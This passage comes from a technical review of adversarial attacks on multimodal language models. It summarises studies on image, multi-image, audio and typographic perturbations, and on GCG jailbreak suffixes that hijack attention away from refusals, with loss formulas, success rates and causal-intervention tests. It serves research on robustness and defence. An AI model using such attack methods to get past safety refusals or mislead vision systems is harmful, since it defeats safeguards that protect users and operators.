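These are large effects on models the attacker couldn't inspect. FOA, the strongest of the three main comparison attacks, lowered the caption score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B only to 47.2. But the comparison favours MABA, because the other three attacks pull the image towards a chosen target, while the test only measures whether the caption is wrong. MABA also uses the correct caption during optimisation, and Li and colleagues took the test images from the same collection of photographs they used to train the projection.

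Average accuracy fell least on yes-or-no questions, from 83% to 69%. On questions that ask for a number, accuracy fell from 58% to 35%. A model can often answer a yes-or-no question by guessing or from a vague idea of the scene, but counting requires separate objects to remain distinct, and MABA's second term works against this.

The size of the language model made little difference, as Qwen2.5-VL did about equally badly under attack with 3 billion and with 72 billion parameters. In the InternVL3 family, the models with the largest vision encoder resisted best, although they also had larger language models. This suggests that most of the damage occurs in the encoder, before the language model attends to the image. But the encoder also has attention layers, and the test doesn't separate their contribution from that of the features.

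Every attack Li and colleagues examined reduced the ten largest singular values, even attacks that didn't target them, and stronger attacks tended to reduce them more. This supports the idea that the attacks share a mechanism. But the reduction may be a symptom of the model's failure rather than its cause, and the same is true of a fading spot on an attention map.

### Attention as a guide to where to attack

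Kwak, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, use attention only to decide which parts of the image to alter, and in what order. Their attack, SAGA, asks Qwen3-VL-8B to caption the original photograph and takes from this a single attention map, which it never updates. It uses the map to pick 30 overlapping regions, starting with those that receive the most attention, and alters them one after the other. The objective, which includes no attention weights, is to bring the image's CLIP embedding closer to that of a target text.

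Kwak and colleagues choose high-attention regions because pixel changes there have more effect. They made a single small change in many regions and found that the objective usually responded more where attention was higher. Since each pixel may change by only 16/255, they don't want to use that allowance on areas with little influence.

SAGA had the highest success rate on all ten models tested. It reached 52% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 42% on GPT-5 mini and 65% on the largest Qwen3-VL, compared with 36%, 36% and 62% for the best earlier attack on each. An attempt counted as successful if another language model rated the caption's similarity to the target text above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

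The attention map accounts for only a small part of that improvement. Kwak and colleagues ran the same schedule with random regions and with the regions that received the least attention:

| Regions altered | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-235B |
|---|---|---|
| Most attention | 51.8% | 64.8% |
| Random | 47.2% | 62.9% |
| Least attention | 46.2% | 60.5% |

On Gemini, the schedule with random regions beats the best earlier attack by 11 points, and the attention map adds fewer than 5. With 1,000 images, the 1.9-point difference between the first two rows on Qwen could easily be due to chance. Moving from region to region matters more, since the attack's average success rate over four models fell from 49% to 35% when it stayed on a single region of high attention.

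Kwak and colleagues also measured how the attack changes attention, which bears on the difference between suppressed attention and damaged features. They expected that altering the most-attended region would lower its attention and that the softmax would spread the freed weight proportionally over the other regions, which assumes that the other logits stay the same. Predicted and measured changes had a correlation of 0.41, so the prediction accounts for about 17% of the variation. One reason the fit isn't better is probably that the encoder mixes patches.

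Attacks on random regions also reduced attention to the most-attended region, even though they neither targeted attention nor concentrated on that region. The lost attention shifted elsewhere in no clear pattern. An attack can therefore reduce attention to the main subject of a photograph simply by changing the image's features.

For this reason, a drop in attention under SAGA, MABA or *Forbid Your Attention* would not make any of them an attack on attention. VIP and the attention loss of Silva and colleagues do target attention, and the captioning, segmentation and depth results suggest that this can do more damage than attacking the encoder's output alone. But both methods alter the image and therefore its features, so they don't isolate the effect of attention. A cleaner test is to keep the altered image and restore only the attention. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) reports such a test on a jailbreak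 that suppresses attention to the system prompt. Restoring the attention cut the attack's success rate from 88% to 26%.

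## Attacks on attention between images, text and sound

A user might give a model two photographs and ask whether both show a red bus. The visual tokens of each photograph can describe its bus accurately, but the model still has to combine the two descriptions through attention. If the answer's tokens give almost no weight to the second photograph, the model answers from the first alone. If the second photograph's tokens lose their connection to the label "image 2", the model may report the colour of the wrong bus. In both cases, the model could have answered correctly about each photograph separately.

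Attention between inputs also gives an attacker who controls only one of them a way to affect the others.

### How an error spreads to a clean image

The tokens of an untouched image change in the language model because they attend to earlier tokens. Suppose a perturbation shifts the values of an earlier image's tokens by 1. In the first layer, the clean image's tokens place a share *a* of their attention on the perturbed image, so they pick up an error of *a*. In the next layer, an answer token places 0.3 of its attention on the perturbed image and 0.7 on the clean one. If both layers pass errors on unchanged, the answer token picks up an error of 0.3 + 0.7*a*.

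| Attention from the clean image to the perturbed one (*a*) | Error received directly | Error received through the clean image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

In a model with a causal mask, the first row applies whenever the clean image comes before the perturbed one. When the perturbed image comes first, any perturbation causes some spreading, which an attack can try to increase by raising *a*.

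In *LAMP*, Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues (2026) tried this on models that take several images. They assume an attacker who posts pictures online or places an advertisement on a web page that a model later processes. The attacker can't control the number or order of the other images on the page, and so uses a universal perturbation, a fixed pattern of noise that should work on any photograph. LAMP learns a small set of these patterns, with a perturbation limit of 12/255. Two patterns, each on a different image, worked much better than one, and more than two added little.

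### The five losses in LAMP

Ishmam and colleagues optimise the patterns on Mantis-CLIP, an open model for multi-image tasks, and minimise a weighted sum of five losses. Two of these ignore attention. The language-modelling loss lowers the probability P of each correct next token t, given the sequence s before it:

L_lm = −(1/N) Σ_i log(1 − P(t_{i+1} | s_{1:i}))

The hidden-state loss pushes the model's average hidden state z in each of its L layers away from the one for clean images:

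L_dec = (1/L) Σ_l cos(z_l^adv, z_l^clean)

The paper's abstract describes another constraint as preventing the model from combining information across images. It uses the Pompeiu–Hausdorff distance d between the clean and the attacked attention weights, averaged over heads:

L_h = −(1/L) Σ_l d(A_l^clean, A_l^adv)

This is a distance between two sets, where each member is one token's attention distribution. The attacker finds each distribution's closest match in the other set and keeps the largest of these distances, or the k-th largest in a relaxed version. The attacker does this in both directions and uses the larger result. The loss therefore rewards a large change in attention for a few tokens more than a small change for all of them.

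This formula does not account for the boundaries between images, so a large change within one image counts as much as a change between two. The distance also does not depend on which token each distribution belongs to. Suppose one token divides its attention 0.9 to 0.1 between two images and another divides it 0.1 to 0.9. If the attack swaps the two distributions, both tokens attend mainly to the wrong image, but the distance is zero.

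The contagious loss is a capture objective. With C for the clean tokens, N for the tokens of the perturbed images and H for the number of heads, it is

L_ctg = −(1/LH) Σ_l Σ_h Σ_{i∈C} Σ_{j∈N} A_ij

Minimising the objective raises the attention that clean tokens give to perturbed ones. (The paper's introduction describes the opposite, but the formula and the rest of the text agree on this.) The model then attends more across images, which fits badly with the idea of preventing it from combining them.

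The index-attention suppression loss concerns labels such as "image 1:" in the prompt. An image's tokens can attend to the number just before them, and this helps the model to match the image with a later mention of "image 1". For each image k, with tokens I(k) and its number at position t(k), the attack minimises

L_ias = (1/LH) Σ_l Σ_h Σ_k Σ_{i∈I(k)} A_{i,t(k)}

The aim is a perturbation that works in any position because it doesn't depend on the label. But weakening the link between an image and its label could itself cause errors, since a question about "image 2" is hard to answer if the model can't tell which image that is.

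### What LAMP achieved

Ishmam and colleagues tested the patterns on Mantis-CLIP and on six models not used to build them. The table shows average success rates across five benchmarks of questions about multiple images or video.

| Model | Best earlier attack | LAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Mantis-CLIP (used to build the attack) | 51.5% | 71.9% |
| Mantis-SigLIP | 51.6% | 71.9% |
| Mantis-Idefics2 | 49.2% | 72.4% |
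| VILA-1.5 | 56.1% | 76.2% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 58.5% | 78.9% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 64.4% | 79.9% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 62.5% | 79.4% |
| Mean | 56.3% | 75.8% |

The earlier attacks also learn perturbations on open models, and one of them, Doubly-UAP, already manipulates attention. A lead of almost 20 points over them is large. The absolute success rates are harder to interpret, because the paper counts every wrong output as a success and does not report how often the models are wrong without an attack. A model that already makes more mistakes will therefore have a higher success rate, which probably explains why the attack appears to work better on Qwen-VL-Chat than on the model it was built on, even though attacks usually get weaker when they transfer.

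On NLVR2, which asks whether a statement about two photographs is true, LAMP's success rate against Mantis-CLIP was 52.7%, compared with 30.6% for the best earlier attack. Guessing would give 50%, so LAMP reduced the model to about chance level.

LAMP seems to keep much of its advantage when there is only one image. In Ishmam and colleagues' single-image tests on MM-Vet and LLaVA-Bench, it led the best of three earlier attacks by 21 to 24 points on each of three models.

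The tables also appear to contain copying errors. Two earlier attacks have identical scores on all five benchmarks for Mantis-CLIP, and one of them has the same scores on VILA-1.5 as on LLaVA-1.6. These apparent errors make the size of LAMP's lead less certain.

### How much the attention losses add

Ishmam and colleagues also added the losses step by step on Mantis-CLIP:

| Losses | Mantis-Eval | NLVR2 | BLINK |
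|---|---|---|---|
| Language modelling only | 59.6% | 30.7% | 64.7% |
| Hidden states added | 63.7% | 36.6% | 69.7% |
| Attention distance added | 68.7% | 44.4% | 74.3% |
| These three and contagious | 71.9% | 50.5% | 80.9% |
| These three and index suppression | 70.3% | 49.3% | 82.6% |
| All five | 73.4% | 52.7% | 84.9% |

Adding the three attention losses to the two that ignore attention gains 10 to 16 points. That is a much larger gain than the attention term gave the robot patch of Lu and colleagues or AttnGCG. Differences of 2 or 3 points on Mantis-Eval could be due to chance because it has only 217 questions, but NLVR2 has almost 7,000 and BLINK has 1,900.

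The effects of the contagious and index-suppression losses overlap. On BLINK, they add 6.5 and 8.3 points separately but only 10.5 together. Neither loss necessarily works as its name suggests. The contagious loss counts clean text tokens as well as clean image tokens, so an attack can satisfy it by making the question and answer attend directly to the perturbed images, without involving the clean ones.

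The attack still depends on position. It worked best with the first two images perturbed and slightly less well with the last two, as we would expect if some of the error spreads forward through clean images. In one example, the model wrongly picked the same photograph as the more developed place even after the researchers swapped the two, so this mistake followed the picture rather than its position. The paper doesn't compare the effect of position with and without the index-suppression loss, which would directly test whether the loss serves its purpose.

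### Did the clean images change?

In one sample input, perturbations trained with the contagious loss alone did make clean tokens attend more to the perturbed images. To measure whether this corrupts the clean tokens, Ishmam and colleagues define a contamination index:

CI = (1/(|C||N|)) Σ_{i∈C} Σ_{j∈N} A_ij · cosdist(h_i, h_j)

Here cosdist is the cosine distance between the hidden states of a clean and a perturbed token. On Mantis-Eval, the index was 0.14 without the contagious loss and 0.31 with it, while the attack's success rate rose from 61.1% to 73.4%. (The ablation gives 70.3% without this loss, so the gain is either 12 points or 3.)

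This index is poor evidence of spreading. It includes the attention weights that the loss directly increases, so it would tend to rise even if the clean tokens did not change. And it would fall if a clean token took on the content of a perturbed one, because their hidden states would become more alike.

The values also don't fit the formula. A token's attention weights sum to at most 1 and a cosine distance is at most 2, so the index can't exceed 2/|N|. A value of 0.31 would require six or fewer perturbed tokens, but two images contain far more, so the researchers must have scaled the index in some other way. Comparing the hidden states of a clean image's tokens with and without the perturbation on its neighbour would be more informative.

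### Earlier attacks on images and text together

In *Probing the Robustness of Vision-Language Pretrained Models*, Guan, Ding and colleagues (2024) changed both the image and the question using JMTFA, an attack that requires full access to the model. They tested it on ViLT, VisualBERT, LXMERT and VLE, older vision-language encoders that choose an answer from a fixed list instead of writing text. The results are therefore limited evidence about current multimodal language models, which they leave to future work.

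JMTFA uses attention relevance scores, which combine attention weights with gradients. In each layer, it multiplies every attention score A by its gradient ∇A, which measures how strongly the output responds to that score. It then discards negative results, averages over the heads h and multiplies the layers together:

Â = Π_l E_h[(A ⊙ ∇A)⁺]

In a single layer, the method multiplies a token's attention score by its gradient to get the token's relevance. A token with a score of 0.6 and a gradient of 0.1 has a relevance of 0.06, while one with a score of 0.2 and a gradient of 0.5 has a relevance of 0.10, so the token with less attention is more relevant. In models with separate image and text streams, the method also includes cross-attention scores.

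The paper describes JMTFA as targeting these scores, but the algorithm computes them first and then uses them to guide its changes to the image and question. It weights the image features by their relevance when it perturbs the pixels, and replaces up to three of the question's most relevant words with substitutes from a language model. The paper's attention maps shift, for example away from the doors that a question asks about, but the objective doesn't specifically reward this.

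The table shows attack success rates on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs. The success rate is the share of the model's initially correct answers that the attack changed. The last column shows the rate we would expect if the image and text attacks succeeded independently.

| Model | Image only | Text only | Both | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT | 58.0% | 51.0% | 85.5% | 79.4% |
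| VisualBERT | 53.4% | 37.7% | 76.5% | 71.0% |
| LXMERT | 55.5% | 59.5% | 84.1% | 82.0% |
| VLE | 68.1% | 66.5% | 88.3% | 89.3% |

Two separate attacks would thus achieve most of the joint attack's effect. The two may interact a little more than the table suggests, because questions vulnerable to one attack are probably more vulnerable to the other too. On a test of spatial reasoning, however, the joint attack succeeded on LXMERT less often than the text attack alone (54.0% of cases against 59.7%), even though the paper says attacking both inputs was consistently better.

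Some of the changed questions may also have had a different right answer, so a model that changed its answer did not necessarily fail. Five students rated how well the new questions kept the original meaning, and the average ratings were only 0.42 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The contribution of the relevance scores is also doubtful. On VQAv2, JMTFA beat the combined baselines on three of the four models. On the fourth, LXMERT, ordinary projected gradient descent combined with a standard word-replacement attack succeeded in 94.3% of cases, compared with 80.2% for JMTFA.

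*Transferable Multimodal Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2024) presents the Transferable Multimodal Attack (TMM), another attack guided by attention. According to a published summary, TMM uses cross-attention to find the image regions and words that matter most to the model's decision, then perturbs those regions and replaces those words. Another loss pushes the image and text representations towards being orthogonal, which makes them harder to match.

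The models tested include ALBEF, CLIP and BLIP, which are older than today's multimodal language models. According to a listing of the conference talk, Wang and colleagues also demonstrated the attack on large generative vision-language models, but the listing gives no success rates. CLIP encodes images and text separately, with no attention between them, so the attack can only succeed on CLIP by changing features, not by disrupting cross-attention.

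### Attacking a video model through its sound

Some attackers control only the sound, for instance through a loudspeaker near the camera. In *SOUNDBREAK*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) added noise to the soundtracks of videos and left the picture and the question unchanged. They optimised one perturbation for many clips, with full access to the model VideoLLaMA2.

Three of their six objectives target attention, and they cite AttnGCG as part of the motivation. Vision suppression minimises the sum of the video tokens' attention logits across all layers and heads. Audio amplification maximises the same sum for the audio tokens. Attention randomisation generates random logits within the range of the real ones and pushes the model's attention towards the resulting distribution.

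Computing the suppression loss from logits avoids the small gradients of the softmax, but a perturbation can then improve the loss without changing the attention weights. For example, lowering every logit by 3 has this effect, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

The table shows the share of originally correct answers that became wrong on AVQA, a multiple-choice test about videos with sound. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the power of the original sound with that of the added noise, and is 0 dB when the two are equal.

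| Objective | Attack success | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the probability of the right answer | 10.3% | −11.5 dB |
| Change the audio encoder's output | 89.1% | −1.8 dB |
| Suppress attention to video | 18.7% | −1.0 dB |
| Amplify attention to audio | 56.2% | 0.3 dB |
| Randomise attention | 17.2% | 0.1 dB |
| Change the hidden states | 15.1% | 0.6 dB |
| All six | 96.0% | −6.2 dB |

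Amplifying attention to the audio was by far the most effective attention objective, but changing the encoder's output, with no attention term, worked much better. Adding the other five objectives, including attention, to the encoder objective raised the success rate by only 7 percentage points.

The ranking may partly reflect how long each optimisation ran. Attacks optimised to lower the probability of the right answer succeeded in 10% of cases here, but in more than 80% when Hussain and colleagues ran the optimisation for much longer.

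Capture probably works better than suppression here because the noise changes the keys of the audio tokens directly. It can affect attention to the video only indirectly, for instance by changing the queries of text tokens that have attended to the audio. The results by layer fit this explanation. Audio amplification worked best when it targeted layers 1–10 of 28, with a success rate of 39.8%. Vision suppression worked best at 27.9% when it targeted layers 11–18, by which point information from the audio could already have reached other tokens. It was less successful when it targeted all layers.

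Some of these perturbations have a signal-to-noise ratio near 0 dB, which means the added noise is about as powerful as the original sound, so a listener would presumably notice it. Hussain and colleagues describe them as having low perceptual distortion because the spectrogram changes little by a measure of image similarity. With all six objectives, the noise is about four times as powerful as the original sound.

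The perturbations were also quite specific to the data they were trained on. On Music-AVQA, a set of questions about musical performances, the three attention objectives changed only 8% to 10% of the correct answers. Attacks without an attention objective transferred only weakly to two newer models, Qwen 2.5 Omni and Qwen 3 Omni, and the researchers did not test transfer for attacks with one. They added all the noise digitally, so the loudspeaker attack remains hypothetical.

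These studies offer little evidence about how attacks through the video itself affect attention. Hussain and colleagues don't alter the picture. LAMP averaged 80.0% on the video benchmark MVBench, compared with 63.1% for the best earlier attack, but its losses treat frames as separate images and contain no term for time. In a model with a causal mask, a perturbed early frame could affect every later one, but neither study measures how far such an effect would spread.

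## Whether the shift in attention causes the failure

An attack that makes a model miss the bus in a photograph changes the queries, keys, values and hidden states in many layers at once. The attention weights change with them, so an attention map nearly always looks different after a successful attack. To find out whether the shift in attention caused the wrong answer, we need to know what the model would have answered if everything else had changed but the attention had stayed the same.

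Suppose one head's output is the attention weight on the bus multiplied by the value of the bus token. In the clean image the weight is 0.8 and the value is 1. The attack lowers the weight to 0.4 and the value to 0.5. If a researcher could swap weights and values between the two images, the head would give these outputs:

| | Clean values | Attacked values |
|---|---|---|
| Clean weights | 0.8 | 0.4 |
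| Attacked weights | 0.4 | 0.2 |

If the model detects the bus only when the output is at least 0.3, restoring either the attention weights or the values is enough to correct the answer. With a threshold of 0.5, restoring only one is not enough. A test that restores only the attention weights can therefore make attention look like the whole cause or no cause at all, depending on the threshold.

Attack studies offer three kinds of evidence on this question. The weakest is a correlation between attention shifts and successful attacks. Stronger evidence comes from attacks that optimise attention directly, if researchers compare the attack with and without the attention term in its loss. A difference shows that the term helps but not how, because the new perturbation also changes the value vectors. The strongest evidence comes from intervention, where researchers keep the attacked input fixed,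 change the attention inside the model and check whether the output changes.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Doubts about attention maps predate most of these attacks. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied text models with an attention layer on top of a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions. One model classified a film review as negative and attended strongly to the word "waste", which looks like a sensible reason. Jain and Wallace then held the rest of the model fixed, searched for other attention weights, and found a set that favoured the word "was" and gave the same prediction.

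They found such alternatives for many inputs in every dataset, and randomly shuffling the weights often barely changed the output. The weights also agreed only loosely with a gradient-based measure of each word's importance. On a scale where 1 means an identical ranking and 0 means no relation, the average agreement ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets, compared with 0.48 to 0.84 for a much simpler encoder that processes each word separately.

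Jain and Wallace suspect that the difference arises because a BiLSTM mixes information across words. The vector at the position of "waste" can hold information from the whole review, so a high weight there doesn't mean that the word itself mattered. The same problem applies to visual tokens, because the encoder has already mixed information across patches.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to Jain and Wallace's search for alternative attention weights. A trained model computes its attention weights using parameters learned together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace instead chose new weights separately for each text, which left so much freedom that it isn't surprising they found alternatives. Even if another explanation exists, the original weights may still provide a good one.

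They also checked whether the models needed attention at all. On one news dataset, a model forced to give every word the same weight had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.960, compared with 0.964 for ordinary attention. Changing the weights is unlikely to matter much in a task like that. On hospital records of diabetes, equal weights lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706, so the attention layer did contribute there.

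Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole models to imitate the original predictions while attending differently. On film reviews, one such model scored 0.905, about the same as the original, although its attention differed by 0.615 out of a possible 0.693. They then gave its attention weights to a simple model that sees each word in isolation. The simple model scored 0.700 with these weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.905 with the original weights. The original weights had therefore captured something about which words matter that the alternative weights had lost. The result was similar on two of the other three datasets, but on anaemia records the alternative weights were as useful as the originals.

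Such alternatives are also easier to find for some tasks than for others. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) applied the same training method to question answering and to judging whether one sentence follows from another, and the method did not produce different attention for either task.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "explanation". Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, from a faithful one, which describes what produced the output. An attention map can be plausible without being faithful. Only faithfulness is of much use for research on attacks. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that their results should make researchers cautious about treating attention as the only faithful explanation.

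These results do not show that shifts in attention are harmless. They come from small recurrent models with a single attention layer, without attacks on their inputs. A multimodal transformer has hundreds of heads whose outputs feed later layers, so a shift has many more ways to affect the model's output.

### Weights and the vectors they multiply

Attention maps also leave out the value vectors. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) therefore proposes measuring a token's contribution by the length of the product, ‖α f(x)‖. Here α is the token's attention weight, and f(x) is its value vector after the head's output matrix has transformed it.

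The two measures differed greatly in BERT, an early transformer for text. BERT gives large weights to the separator token that marks the end of a passage. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the vectors those weights multiply are short, so the separator contributes little. Weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69 across occurrences of the separator, compared with −0.25 for commas and full stops and −0.06 for ordinary words. This also helps explain an earlier finding that changing the weight on the separator hardly affects BERT's predictions.

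A token with a small attention weight can also contribute a lot to the output. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives the example of a weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 20. The product has length 2, twice what a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1 would give. In GPT-2, tokens that receive little attention can have much longer value vectors than tokens that receive more. An attacker could therefore change the output considerably by moving a small share of attention to such a token, and the attention map would look almost the same.

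A vector's length doesn't show what a token contributed either, because two long vectors that point in opposite directions can cancel out. Researchers also have to consider direction.

### What correlation and optimisation can show

*Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* compared an adversarial patch with a patch of random noise. The random patch left the robot model's attention largely stable, whereas the adversarial patch drew attention to itself, and this shift persisted into the last layer. The comparison rules out the possibility that any odd-looking patch would have the same effect, but the adversarial patch may still corrupt the model's features and shift attention only as a result.

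Comparing successes with failures of the same attack also helps. Wang and colleagues, who developed the Attention Hijacking attack, paired their altered images with new questions. The answer's tokens kept attending mainly to the image when the attack still worked, but not when it failed. This attention could be an effect of success, though, because a response that ignores the question will presumably draw on the image more, whatever made the model ignore the question.

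They then optimised attention directly, which raised the success rate considerably. We would expect this if attention matters, but an extra term in the objective can also help for other reasons.

A-SAGE shows how hard these reasons are to separate. Zheng, Li and Liu, in *Manipulating the Mind’s Eye*, presented this attack at the AAAI conference in 2026. It makes a vision transformer mislabel a photograph and changes the heat map that is supposed to explain the label. Its attention term neither captures attention for a chosen patch nor suppresses it on a chosen object. It scatters attention by raising the entropy of the weights:

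H = −Σ_j A_ij log₂ A_ij

If a token gives one of four patches a weight of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.24 bits. With equal weights it is 2 bits, the maximum for four patches.

Another loss term targets the explanation of the model's prediction. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the model's score for a label back through the layers and assigns each patch a share of it, called the patch's relevance. Zheng and colleagues identify the most relevant patches in the clean image, then push their relevance down and that of all other patches up. A classification loss drives the model away from the correct label.

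They built the attack on DeiT-Dis, a vision transformer, with a perturbation limit of 16/255, and measured its average success rate with and without the extra terms:

| Losses | Vision transformers | Convolutional networks | MLP-type networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 76.0% | 30.6% | 59.8% |
| Attention entropy added | 79.9% | 36.5% | 64.6% |
| Relevance added | 80.0% | 36.9% | 65.0% |
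| All three | 83.0% | 39.9% | 68.2% |

(The average for vision transformers appears to include DeiT-Dis itself, where the full attack always succeeds. Without it, the 83.0% becomes 80.6%.)

Most of the attack's success comes from the classification loss. With that loss alone, the attack beats all nine earlier attacks in the paper's comparison, the best of which averages about 65% on the same eight transformers. The attention term adds 4 points. It adds more on convolutional networks, which have no attention layers, so its benefit there must come from changes to the image's features. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the term keeps the perturbation from fitting DeiT-Dis too closely, which would help with transfer whether or not attention causes the errors.

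They call the result "explanation whitewashing" because the new heat map seems to justify the wrong label. In one example, ViT-B misclassifies an espresso as eggnog, and its heat map shifts to the white froth. But the attacked model may have relied on the froth, in which case the heat map accurately shows the basis for the wrong label. Covering the froth and checking whether the label changes would help settle this.

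The relevance term isn't obviously designed to produce such a justification either. In the published algorithm, it uses the relevance scores for the correct label throughout, so it distorts the explanation of why the image might show an espresso. Zheng and colleagues also report that the old and new heat maps have a similarity near zero, which means that the explanation changed a lot, but not that it became false. A-SAGE is decent evidence that a tidy heat map doesn't make a prediction trustworthy, but rather weak evidence about what caused the misclassification.

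### Cutting the path from a suffix to the reply

The most thorough intervention study, *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025), examined GCG, the text jailbreak that AttnGCG extends. Most of its experiments used Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google.

In a chat model's input, a few fixed template tokens come between the adversarial suffix and the first word of the answer. They mark the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. Ben-Tov and colleagues applied attention knockout to 1,000 successful jailbreaks. Without changing the prompt, they blocked one group of later tokens from attending to the suffix by setting the relevant attention logits to minus infinity in every layer. They then counted how many of the attacks failed.

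Almost all of the attacks failed when the template tokens couldn't attend to the suffix. When the researchers instead blocked the opening words of the reply from attending to it, the attacks failed only occasionally. AttnGCG's attention score covers the tokens of the target reply, so Wang and colleagues observed and optimised attention where blocking it usually makes little difference, at least in Gemma2.

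However, the near-total failure is less surprising than it looks, because the knockout had to restore something close to the original refusal, at least for the first word. The causal mask already prevents the request's tokens from attending to the suffix. If the template tokens can't attend to it either, their state is nearly the same as if the attacker had sent the request alone, which the model would normally refuse.

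Ben-Tov and colleagues dealt with part of this by starting the reply with words of agreement and letting the model continue. For most suffixes, cutting the path to the template tokens still made more than 60% of the attacks fail. So the suffix does more through this path than make the model start by agreeing.

They also tested the reverse on 300 failed attacks, each paired with a successful attack on the same request. They copied the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one. This made the failed attack succeed in most cases, even though its prompt kept the ineffective suffix. Also copying the outputs at the first few tokens of the reply raised the success rate only slightly.

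These tests are strong evidence that the decisive information passes through attention at the template tokens. They provide less evidence about the size of the attention weights, because knockout removes a token's weight and value together, and a copied attention output combines both. A suffix with a modest attention weight but a value vector that strongly affects the output would produce the same results.

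To measure each part of the prompt's contribution, Ben-Tov and colleagues extended the approach of Kobayashi and colleagues. For a group of tokens T, they add up the weighted vectors that T sends to the last template token in one layer, and compare the sum Y_T with the total attention output Y:

dominance = ⟨Y_T, Y⟩ / ‖Y‖²

The angle brackets denote a dot product, so the score counts only the part of a contribution that points in the same direction as the total. Suppose the suffix contributes (4, 1) and everything else contributes (0, 1). The total is (4, 2), with a squared length of 20. The suffix's dominance is (16 + 2)/20 = 0.9, and the rest has 0.1. The scores for all tokens add up to 1.

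GCG suffixes were about 1.5 times as dominant as other suffixes, including a handwritten jailbreak. In one example, the request's influence faded after about the seventh layer, and the suffix dominated after the fifteenth. Suffixes that worked on more kinds of request also tended to be more dominant, with a moderate rank correlation of 0.55 across 350 suffixes in the twentieth layer. The trend held among attacks that the model refused, so it isn't just a by-product of success. However, the correlation doesn't establish that dominance causes the failure.

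The experiment that bears most directly on the weights leaves the path open and only narrows it. Ben-Tov and colleagues took the largest 1% of the attention weights from the template tokens to the user's text and reduced them to a tenth, without telling the software which part of the text was the suffix. They ran this on 1,500 jailbreak prompts per model, chosen so that 60% succeeded beforehand:

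| Model | Success before | Success with reduced weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60.0% | 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% | 16.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% | 23.7% |

On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, accuracy fell by at most 1 point, so the models still worked. The results are good evidence that GCG depends on a small number of large attention weights. Reducing a random 1% of the weights would be a useful comparison, since some successful jailbreaks may fail after any disturbance. The results also cover only one family of attacks, on fairly small text models.

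### Interventions on images

The best intervention evidence on images comes from typographic attacks, in which the attacker writes a misleading word on an object or a picture. A model may then classify a banana labelled "firearm" as a firearm. Such an attack needs no optimisation and doesn't target attention, but the word can still influence the model through attention.

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the attention heads in CLIP that carry information about written words. They added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of the class token's attention to the image went to the text. Most heads did not favor the text. A few heads in the second half of the model attended to it far more than the rest, and the class token began to contain clear information about the word after these layers.

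To test whether the heads contribute to the failure, Hufe and colleagues set their contributions to the class token to zero, one head after another, starting with those whose attention favored text most. They kept a head off only if this improved accuracy on photographs with misleading words, and stopped before accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 1 percentage point. No model lost more than about a tenth of its heads.

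Switching off selected attention heads in the ViT-L version of CLIP raised accuracy on ImageNet photographs with misleading words from 51.9% to 72.2%, and lowered accuracy on the ordinary versions from 79.8% to 79.5%. The researchers chose heads that improved accuracy on this type of image when switched off, so some improvement was expected. The gains on other collections are more convincing. On RTA-100, a set of real photographs of typographic attacks, accuracy rose from 54.4% to 71.0%. In a medical version of CLIP that classifies skin lesions, misleading text had lowered accuracy by up to 22 points, and switching off heads recovered up to 19 points.

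Switching off a head removes both its attention weights and its values, as knockout does. Hufe and colleagues also tested changing only the weights. In the selected heads, they set the share of attention that the class token gives to itself, then scaled its attention to the patches so that the total stayed at 1. For example, if the class token gives itself 0.6 and two patches 0.1 and 0.3, raising its own share to 0.8 leaves the patches with 0.05 and 0.15. The patches keep their relative weights, and the image doesn't change.

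The misleading word affected the label less when the class token attended more to itself, and more when the token attended more to the patches. (The figure's caption describes the opposite, but the text and the formula agree with each other.) This is about as close as the image studies come to showing that the amount of attention causes an error. But the misleading word is legible in the picture, whereas an almost invisible perturbation may damage the features long before these heads process them. Turning attention down would then help much less.

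Hufe and colleagues acknowledge that the result also doesn't carry over directly to LLaVA and similar models. The language model in these systems takes the patch tokens as input, and those tokens can encode the misleading word even if the class token never receives it.

The experiment in *Seeing No Evil* is closer to the attacks on multimodal language models. To restore attention to Qwen-VL's system prompt, the researchers added 2 to the attention logits of the prompt's tokens. This multiplies each token's weight before normalization by e², or about 7.4, so a system prompt that held 5% of a head's attention would then hold about 28%. Because the jailbreak then mostly failed, they conclude that suppressed attention is "causally necessary" for the attack.

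The boost's success doesn't establish that lost attention caused the failure. Extra attention to safety instructions might make a model refuse more often whatever the attack had done to it, particularly if the added 2 pushes attention above its normal level. A more convincing test would restore the exact attention weights from the clean image and try the same boost on a jailbreak that leaves attention to the system prompt unchanged. If the boost stopped that attack equally well, it would be a useful safeguard but poor evidence about the cause.

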